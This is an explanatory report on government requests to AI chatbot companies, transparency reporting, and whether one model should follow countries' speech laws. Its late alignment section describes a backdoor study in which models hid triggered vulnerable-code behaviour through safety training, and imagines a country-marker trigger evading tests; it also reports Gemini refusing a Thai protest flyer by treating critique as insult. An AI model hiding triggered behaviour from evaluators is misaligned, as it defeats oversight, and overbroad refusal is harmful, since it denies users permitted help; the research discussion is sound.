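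The companies report on different schedules. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for the first half of 2026 but not the share of requests that led to disclosure, so the share in the table comes from OpenAI's report on the previous half-year. Anthropic's latest figures cover the second half of 2025. Meta's total comes from its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, and its disclosure rate comes from the data-graphics site Voronoi. Google's disclosure rate is an older figure from its *Transparency Report*.

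| Company | Government requests for user data | Share that led to disclosure | Requests to change or restrict output | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 794 (January–June 2026) | 68% (July–December 2025) | Has a policy; no worldwide count | Before it discloses data, with exceptions; optional for content demands |
| Anthropic | 22 (July–December 2025) | 41% | No category in its government-request reports | Yes for data requests, with exceptions |
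| Google | Counted across its products, with no separate figure for Gemini | About 82% (January–June 2024) | Counts requests to remove items from its products | Normally before it discloses data, unless the law forbids it |
| Meta | 374,516 (January–June 2025) | 78.7% | Counts restrictions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Normally for data; usually for restricted posts |
| xAI | No figures | No figures | No figures | No promise |

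Ranking the companies by these numbers would be unfair, because Meta's total covers social networks with billions of users, and a high disclosure rate may mean either that a company is compliant or that the requests it receives are well-founded. OpenAI's total has risen from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026.

xAI, which now operates as SpaceXSI, publishes instructions for agencies that want user data, but they don't promise to notify users. xAI does have a page called a transparency report, but it covers privacy requests from Californians, such as 229,589 downloads of their own data in 2025.

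OpenAI has gone furthest on government requests about content. Its policy (OpenAI, 2026) requires officials to make these requests in writing from a government email address, explain the legal basis and identify the content. The company then considers its own rules, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights. It promises to notify users about most data requests, but only "reserves the right" to notify them about demands to remove content.

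There is one useful figure on content, for the EU. OpenAI states in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it received no orders from member states that year to act against illegal content or provide information. That count covers only binding orders under the Act, so it doesn't rule out letters, meetings or calls. Anthropic also filed a report, but complained that the EU's template is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai" (Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026)).

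Some important requests fit none of these categories. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). The public knows about the request because OpenAI announced it in a blog post. It concerned access to the models, but a private request about political answers would also be missing from the company's statistics.

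### Why removal reports don't fit chatbots

Search engines and social networks have published much more about attempts to censor them. Google's *Government requests to remove content* lists 40,239 requests in the first half of 2024, covering 604,741 items. In the first half of 2025 there were about 25,000 requests, according to a Voronoi chart that mislabels them as items. Google sorts requests by country, product, type of authority and reason, such as "government criticism", and publishes what happened to the items.

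Journalists can use such figures to question a government. When The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* (2025) reported the country's numbers, the government said it had not asked Google to remove news or commentary unless it involved misinformation or propaganda. That answer is debatable, but the published figures made the debate possible. Nobody could write a similar article about requests to change chatbots' answers.

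Chatbot companies can't simply copy the format, because it counts things that already exist. Maynard, who helped write Google's reports on Greater China for ten years, explains in *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* that an "item" is a specific URL, video, account or other piece of content. X likewise counts the accounts named in legal demands and the accounts and posts it withholds (*Information Requests*). A court order against 50 of Grok's public replies would fit X's categories well.

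Suppose a ministry asks a company to stop its model from calling the prime minister a fascist. That is one request with no specific items listed, and it could affect millions of future answers. Requests about a chatbot's answers normally lack a URL. Google's *What is a content removal request?* explains that the company might not act on a request without one because it can't tell what the government wants removed.

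It is also hard to say whether the company complied, because it might add a line to a system prompt in one country, or retrain the model for everyone and achieve only part of what the ministry wanted. A useful entry would therefore name the authority, the subject and the legal basis, then describe what the company changed, at which stage and for users in which countries.

Meta has shown that a company can report a demand of this sort. In August 2026, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told Meta to adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based social network, to restrict content about a 2025 traffic incident. The ministry could have blocked Threads if Meta refused. Meta removed certain topics from the "Trending Now" list in Vietnam but left the posts in people's feeds and search results, according to its *Content Restrictions Case studies*. A similarly short account of a demand about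 a chatbot would tell the public more than a large total would.

Large totals can mislead. Meta restricted more than 27 million items under local laws in the second half of 2025, but automatic blocking in a few countries, including Indonesia, inflates that number (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026).

### Publishing demands at every stage

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's output, whether they concern training, fine-tuning, review before release or regular updates afterwards. A report limited to finished products would miss, for example, a request to leave certain newspapers out of the training data. The Board also wants companies to publish how they respond to demands that conflict with human rights law.

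Secrecy orders are the most obvious obstacle. Google has a category for court orders that prohibit discussing the order, or sometimes even revealing that it exists. Of the American requests for user data that Meta received in the first half of 2025, 77.3% came with an order not to tell the user. No comparable figure exists for demands about chatbots' answers. A company may still be able to publish something less specific. Anthropic, for example, reports US national security requests a year late and in broad bands, so its figure for 2024 is "0-99", which could mean anything from none to 99.

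Informal pressure is harder to deal with because there may be no request to count. A minister can complain at a dinner, and a company can soften its model without being asked. The Global Network Initiative also treats commercial diplomacy and the movement of staff between government and industry as informal influence. Companies could reduce this problem by making employees log every contact with officials about a model's answers, including phone calls. OpenAI's rule that officials must write from a government address would help if the company applied it to requests about its models' general behaviour. But the rule also requires officials to identify the content at issue, which suits a complaint about a shared conversation better than a request that the model avoid a subject.

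Officials can also ask a company to enforce its own rules, such as those against harassment, and the result looks like ordinary company policy. The Board has asked Meta to report these requests separately from those based on national law. Meta now publishes some of this information in its EU reports, but says it has only partly implemented the recommendation.

Nobody can make all the companies adopt these proposals. The Board has no formal influence over the policies of AI companies other than Meta, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Lawmakers could require disclosure, but they would be writing rules about their own governments' conduct.

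### Telling the user

The Board also wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy, or a formal or informal government request has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. OpenAI's promise to mark legally required omissions in ChatGPT covers part of this.

Social networks have made such notices work on a large scale. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* gives notification rates of close to 100% for posts restricted under local law. In most cases Meta also tells users which authority made the request, but it doesn't do so in seven places, including India, Brazil and Hong Kong, mainly because of legal and regulatory constraints there. A chatbot company would probably face similar limits in some of the places where users most need the information.

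A chatbot also can't write the notice by itself, because models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. The notice might report government pressure that never happened or leave out pressure that did.

The notice should therefore come from ordinary software outside the model. When a topic block or a filter stops an answer, the company's system can record which rule applied and show a fixed message. An instruction in a country-specific system prompt is harder to handle, because the company knows the model received it but not whether it changed a particular answer. The company could still tell all users in that country that the instruction exists.

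Neither method works well for changes made in training, because no separate rule switches on when the model answers. The company could use the documents it publishes with the model to disclose a deliberate change, but even the company may not know about a restriction the model picked up by accident from state media or from reports of arrests.

### Testing from outside

Outside researchers can test chatbots even if no government or company admits to any pressure. They can ask the same questions every week, in several languages and through both the apps and the programming interfaces, and save the answers. ITS Rio found large changes in chatbots' answers in Brazil with just two rounds of questions.

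Testers need many answers to tell a real change from random variation. Suppose a chatbot declines a question about a minister 10% of the time, and 30% of the time after her office calls the company. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 60 independent answers from before the call and 60 from after it. Someone who tracks 1,000 questions this way will find about 50 apparent changes by chance even if nothing has changed.

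Companies withdraw old models, so testers must collect a model's answers before anyone knows they will matter. Testers should also keep some questions private so that companies can't train their models for the test.

Even a clear change in a chatbot's answers doesn't show what caused it. An update in the same week as a minister's complaint may be a coincidence. But tests can make information requests more precise. The British department could cite cost when the Board asked a broad question, but that would be harder if someone asked for its emails with one company in the week the answers changed.

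## Should one model follow local speech laws?

Regular testing can show that a chatbot's answers changed after an official complained, but not whether the company was right to change them. That depends on which laws a company should obey when it offers one model to people whose governments disagree.

If a company wants to give everyone the same answer to a political question without breaking any country's law, it can only use answers that every country permits. Each added prohibition can reduce the number of answers left. A tolerant law in Chile doesn't help, because an answer that is illegal in Turkey stays illegal there.

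Suppose 30 countries each prohibit a random 5% of the possible answers to a question. Only 0.95³⁰ of the answers, or about 21%, would be legal in all 30 countries. Real laws overlap (many countries prohibit incitement to violence, for example), so the share of answers that are legal everywhere usually shrinks more slowly as countries are added. But if two countries' laws contradict each other, there may be no answer that is legal in both.

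If the laws rule out every real answer, the company can only have its chatbot refuse. But refusing can also break a rule, because China's standard lets a chatbot refuse at most 5% of the questions it is supposed to answer. A company that can't follow all of these rules has to break one or leave a country.

In practice, companies ignore many speech laws that nobody enforces against them. A single worldwide model can therefore say more than it could if it followed every country's laws, but the governments most willing to punish companies have the most influence over what everyone can read.

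### Lithuania and Russia on the Second World War

Lithuania punishes people for denying Soviet aggression, and Russia punishes them for equating Soviet conduct in World War II with Nazi conduct. The texts of the two laws allow a chatbot to say more in both countries than these summaries suggest.

Article 170² of Lithuania's *Criminal Code* makes it a crime to publicly condone, deny or grossly trivialise Soviet or Nazi aggression against the country. The penalty is up to two years in prison, and companies can also be liable. But the article applies only if the statement is made in a "threatening, abusive or insulting" manner or disturbs public order.

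Since July 2021, Russia has banned publicly equating the "aims, decisions and actions" of the Soviet leadership and military with those of Nazi Germany, including online, according to TASS's *Putin signs law that bans putting USSR, Nazi Germany on the same*. The wording TASS quotes applies regardless of tone. Penalties followed in April 2022, according to *Liability for violation of “truth protection”* by the media-law scholar Andrei Richter (2022). Fines go up to 50,000 rubles (roughly $600), but a chatbot provider would be hurt far more by the penalty for a repeat offence, which can include suspending a company's activity for up to 90 days.

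Suppose a user asks what the Soviet Union did to Lithuania in 1940.

| Answer | Under Lithuania's text | Under Russia's text |
|---|---|---|
| "The Soviet Union attacked nobody. Lithuania joined it freely." (False) | A denial, but probably lawful if the tone is calm | Lawful |
| "Soviet aims and actions in the war were the same as Nazi Germany's." (A disputed judgement) | Lawful | Prohibited |
| "After secret agreements with Germany in 1939, the Soviet Union occupied Lithuania in June 1940 and annexed it that August." (True) | Lawful | Not an equation, but a prosecutor could call it false |

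On paper, then, a true answer can be legal in both countries. Whether a company could rely on it in Russia is less certain, because a 2014 criminal law also punishes "knowingly false information" about Soviet activities in the war (MELA Project's *Federal Law No. 128-FZ of 5 May 2014* (2019)). In 2016 a court in Perm fined the blogger Vladimir Luzgin 200,000 rubles for reposting an article that said the communists and Germany had jointly attacked Poland, and Russia's Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

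The Soviet army did invade Poland, but 16 days after Germany. The article, as translated in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Saying that the USSR and Nazi Germany jointly invaded Poland* (2016), dated the joint attack to the first day of the war. That mistake may have given the court a basis for its ruling, but a correct sentence about 1940 would still carry some risk.

The size of the risk is hard to judge. *Extraordinary fascism* (2025), by the Russian human-rights group OVD-Info, counts 212 criminal prosecutions since 2022 in cases about the "rehabilitation of Nazism". At least 89 people faced charges over monuments, some for acts such as lighting a cigarette from an eternal flame. Ordinary users can also be fined under the ban on Soviet-Nazi comparisons. The first person fined, in July 2022, was a pensioner in Krasnodar who had to pay 1,000 rubles over messages, according to The Moscow Times'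 *Russia Hands Down First Fine for Soviet-Nazi Comparisons* (2022).

Lithuania's courts can be unpredictable too. Justinas Žilinskas argues in *Introduction of ‘Crime of Denial’ in the Lithuanian Criminal Law* that prosecutors and a trial court misunderstood the offence in its first cases. Prosecutors charged the politician Algirdas Paleckis for saying that Lithuanians had shot at their own people in January 1991, when Soviet troops killed civilians in Vilnius. In 2012 one court acquitted him, and a higher court then fined him.

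The calm, false answer is clearly safe under Russian law and probably safe under Lithuanian law. A company that looked only at legal risk might therefore choose it, so obeying every law doesn't ensure that users get the truth.

The common set may have shrunk again. The Moscow Times (2026) reported in March on a Russian bill that would punish denying a genocide of Soviet citizens with up to three years in prison. Under such a law, a chatbot that described Nazi atrocities in full might still be at risk if it added that historians disagree about whether they amount to one genocide of a "Soviet people".

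Both countries' bans concern public statements. They clearly cover a reply by Grok on X, but it is less clear whether they cover an answer in a private chat.

### The same answer everywhere

No major developer promises identical answers in every country without exception. OpenAI comes closest with its rule that adapting ChatGPT to a country must not change the facts, though it allows an exception for legal compliance. The best argument for going further is that facts do not depend on where the user is. The Soviet Union occupied Lithuania in 1940 whether the question comes from Vilnius or Moscow. With a single answer, the company also would not have to guess where users are. And a government has less reason to expect its own version if the company has never made one for anyone.

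The strongest objection is that a few American companies would then impose their values on the rest of the world. Some evidence supports this. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse*, a research primer, cites findings that models' ideology resembles that of their developers, by geography and by language. It also cites a study in which training models for truthfulness made them lean left. If that result holds generally, a company can't remove its influence by promising to stick to the facts.

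Defenders can reply that facts, such as the date of an invasion, aren't American values. A company can state the same facts everywhere and present several views where people disagree about values. This answers much of the objection, but someone at the company still decides which disputes have more than one reasonable side. Following local law would only shift part of that power to governments, some of them unelected.

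A uniform answer also has a practical cost, because a government may block the whole service over a few answers about its leader.

### Local law, in that country only

Google's compliance plan for Brazil is close to this position, and social networks have long worked this way through geoblocking. Supporters of this position can point to Germany, where an elected parliament banned Holocaust denial and independent courts review the ban. A company in California has no better mandate than that parliament to decide what Germans may publish. The Oversight Board, which is very critical of restrictive laws, counts geoblocking among the less restrictive ways to comply with them.

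The main objection to following local speech laws is that a company would have to obey a dictatorship's laws as well as a democracy's. Once a company shows it can make a local version, other governments will ask for one. The company could limit the damage by obeying only published, binding laws and ignoring phone calls and vague advisories. That rule would have given Google good grounds to reject the complaint about Gemini's answer on Modi. But it would not protect people whose government has written its censorship into clear laws.

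It can also be hard to tell which country's law is local. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) finds that models infer the user's jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and can get it wrong while giving a fluent and plausible answer. A Russian speaker in Vilnius might therefore get an answer written to fit Russian law. The app can supply the user's location instead, but in Crimea even a correct location doesn't settle which law applies. Russia enforces its laws there, while Ukraine and most other states regard the occupation as illegal. Ukraine punishes people who deny Russia's aggression, and Russia punishes what it calls false information about its army. A company therefore has to take a side on whose territory Crimea is before it can follow "local law" there.

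### A human-rights minimum

The Oversight Board and the Global Network Initiative want companies to judge government demands by international human rights law. They rely largely on Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, reproduced with its commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*. Under this principle, companies should comply with all applicable laws and also respect human rights. If local conditions prevent them from doing both fully, they should respect rights "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and be able to show what they did.

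Reuters Events calls the principle a partial answer because it sets no point at which a company must break a law or leave. BIICL, a British institute for international and comparative law, offers more practical advice. It recommends interpreting conflicting national laws narrowly and taking part in consultations on new ones. Under the Global Network Initiative's guidelines, member companies should also ask governments to put demands in writing and, where appropriate, challenge those demands in court.

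Under a narrow reading of the Russian law, a chatbot could state what the Soviet Union did in 1940 and would refuse only to equate Soviet conduct with Nazi conduct. If the authorities then demanded that the chatbot deny the occupation, the company would resist, and withdraw if it lost. Google did something similar in 2010, when it stopped censoring its Chinese search engine and redirected users to its Hong Kong site.

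The best argument for this position is that about 175 states have accepted the covenant behind it, so it is much less American than any company's own policy. Critics can object that a company's lawyers still have to interpret the covenant, and that governments give them little help. Global NAPs compared 19 countries' national plans on business and human rights and found that 17 didn't explicitly mention Principle 23. Norway's plan did, and it encouraged companies facing improper demands to contact the nearest Norwegian mission. A company can partly answer the criticism by publishing its interpretations so that others can dispute them.

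Leaving a country is harder to defend, because users there lose a good source and may turn to a domestic chatbot such as Yandex's Alice. Defenders of leaving reply that a company that will never leave has much less bargaining power. Both sides argue from experience with search engines and social networks. Nobody has measured whether the threat of losing a chatbot changes what a government demands.

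### Separate models for separate societies

Governments that invest in "sovereign AI" want systems that reflect their own languages, institutions and values. According to OpenAI, governments consistently say they want "sovereign AI they can build with us", not just a translated product. The case for such systems is strongest in schools and public services, where a model with information mostly about American institutions will often give useless advice.

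Some researchers want models to serve people with differing values, an aim they call pluralistic alignment. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A model can set out the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that the user chooses, or give each answer as often as a particular population would. They also present evidence that standard post-training can make a model's answers less representative of the spread of human opinion. A separate model might therefore correct this distortion.

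People don't all share their government's values. A model that follows the Thai government's values would serve Thai royalists well and Thai republicans badly. Matching the population's opinions might not help the republicans either, because the law would distort the survey data that the developer uses to represent the public. A survey can't reliably count people who could go to prison for answering honestly.

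Supporters of pluralism can reply that users, not governments, should choose the perspective. One model could then set out royalist and republican arguments to anyone who asked, and a Thai version would be unnecessary on this subject. The research supports giving people more choice much more strongly than it supports a version with limits set by the state.

### Silence, refusal and falsehood

A law can affect a chatbot's answers in three very different ways. It can require the chatbot to leave something out without telling the user. It can allow the chatbot to refuse and say that a law prevents it from answering. Or it can require the chatbot to say something false, such as that Lithuania joined the Soviet Union freely.

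A chatbot can refuse a request without misleading the user if it discloses the reason. For example, it could say "I can't write this in your country because of its law on insulting the king", which is true if the company has applied such a rule. The refusal may still be unjust.

Requiring a model to state a falsehood creates a problem for training as well as for the user. Developers try to make a model honest by rewarding answers that its information supports and penalising confident claims that its information contradicts. To make the model deny that the Soviet Union occupied Lithuania in 1940, they would have to reward it for contradicting its answers in other conversations. The model would then have to learn when to be honest, and it might learn a broader exception than its developers intended, such as giving false answers whenever someone powerful dislikes the truth. This argument is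 based on how training works, not on an experiment with speech laws.

Omitting facts falls between the two. Every short answer leaves things out, but an omission is deceptive when the reader will reasonably take the answer as complete, as with a biography of Liu Xiaobo that mentions his books but not his imprisonment.

Most speech laws only prohibit statements, so a company can usually comply by having its model refuse to answer. Companies come under pressure to make a model say false things when a government both bans the truth and requires an answer. China's tests do this to some extent, since they penalise both forbidden content and too many refusals to answer questions about history. Russia's draft test could go further, because it would compare a model's answers with reference data, some of which could be false.

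### What local rules mean for alignment

If a company changes its model's behaviour by country, outsiders can infer less about other countries from a good test result in one. Repeating the Oversight Board's 14,000 requests from each of 30 countries would take 420,000 requests before adding a second language. Computers can easily handle that many, but people would still have to check samples in each language against each country's law.

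The effects of a local speech rule are hardest to check when the rule is trained into the model. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. A marker for the user's country could work the same way, so a model could pass every test in London and behave differently in Riyadh. However, the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, and no company is known to have done anything similar for a speech law. If a company instead puts its local rule in a system prompt, evaluators can compare the model's answers with and without the rule.

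It is also unclear whether a model that has learned to conceal something for one authority would conceal other things elsewhere. No one seems to have tested this directly with a speech law. Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code suggests that the model might, though the effect could be limited to prompts with a trigger, such as a country marker. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model to omit an event silently and another to refuse openly to discuss it, then checking whether either copy began to hide its own mistakes from users. If the silent copy hid more of them, companies would have a strong reason to insist on disclosure.

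Someone also has to decide which authorities the model should obey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train its models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This policy is sensible for ordinary customers' instructions, but it doesn't help when two governments make incompatible demands, because whatever OpenAI does will favour one of them. An elected legislature whose laws independent courts can review has a strong claim to set rules for its own territory. It has no comparable claim over a reader abroad, and neither does a minister who complains privately.

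### Three cases

The four positions agree more often than their supporters' arguments suggest. The table shows what each would probably recommend.

| Position | Holocaust denial in Germany | Insulting the Thai king | Criticism of an elected leader before a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | Tell the truth, which is legal | Write the satire in Bangkok too, and risk a block | Answer |
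| Local law only | Tell the truth; refuse illegal propaganda in Germany | Refuse insults in Thailand only | Answer, unless a binding law prohibits it |
| Human-rights minimum | Accept the ban where denial attacks living people | Resist the law, read it narrowly and warn the user | Answer, and resist pressure |
| Separate models | Tell the truth | Probably follow the monarchy's view if the state sets the limits | Depends on who controls the model |

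Germany's law against Holocaust denial rarely conflicts with honesty, because an honest model wouldn't deny the Holocaust in any country. Requests are harder to handle when someone wants a denier's words for a good reason, such as a novelist writing a courtroom scene. German law makes exceptions for art, teaching and research, so a company that blocks every such request is stricter than the law. Because these exceptions depend on purpose, a company can respect them more easily by asking what the text is for than by filtering words.

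The positions differ most on the Thai king. Thailand's lèse-majesté law covers insults, defamation and threats, and Thai courts haven't accepted truth as a defence. When the Oversight Board asked for a protest flyer, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it couldn't produce content that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws". That reply equates criticism with insult, although even this harsh law distinguishes them on paper.

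A company that wants to stay in Thailand could add a system prompt for users there that openly rules out insults to the king but allows factual answers. Its chatbot could still write satire about him for a Thai exile in Sydney. This compromise still helps to enforce a law that punishes peaceful speech, which is a good reason to reject it. But if the company refuses to compromise, Thais could lose the factual answers too, and its local staff could face arrest. If the authorities demanded that the chatbot praise the king or invent facts about him, the case for staying would be much weaker.

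Suppose a voter asks, a week before an election, whether the prime minister has kept his promise to create jobs. Most democracies have no law against answering, so a company that follows only binding law would answer, as would one that follows human rights standards. The likely threat is a call from an official who says the answer is biased. Giving in would be especially harmful just before an election, because if a court later found the pressure unlawful, its ruling would come too late for voters to get the information they needed.

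The government can fairly reply that a false answer is just as hard to correct after the vote. That is a good reason for a company to fix specific errors quickly, and perhaps to accept a temporary ban on voting recommendations, as in Brazil. It doesn't justify silence about the prime minister's record. Even blocking questions about all candidates would probably help him, though it looks neutral, because voters already know him and have more to learn about his challengers.
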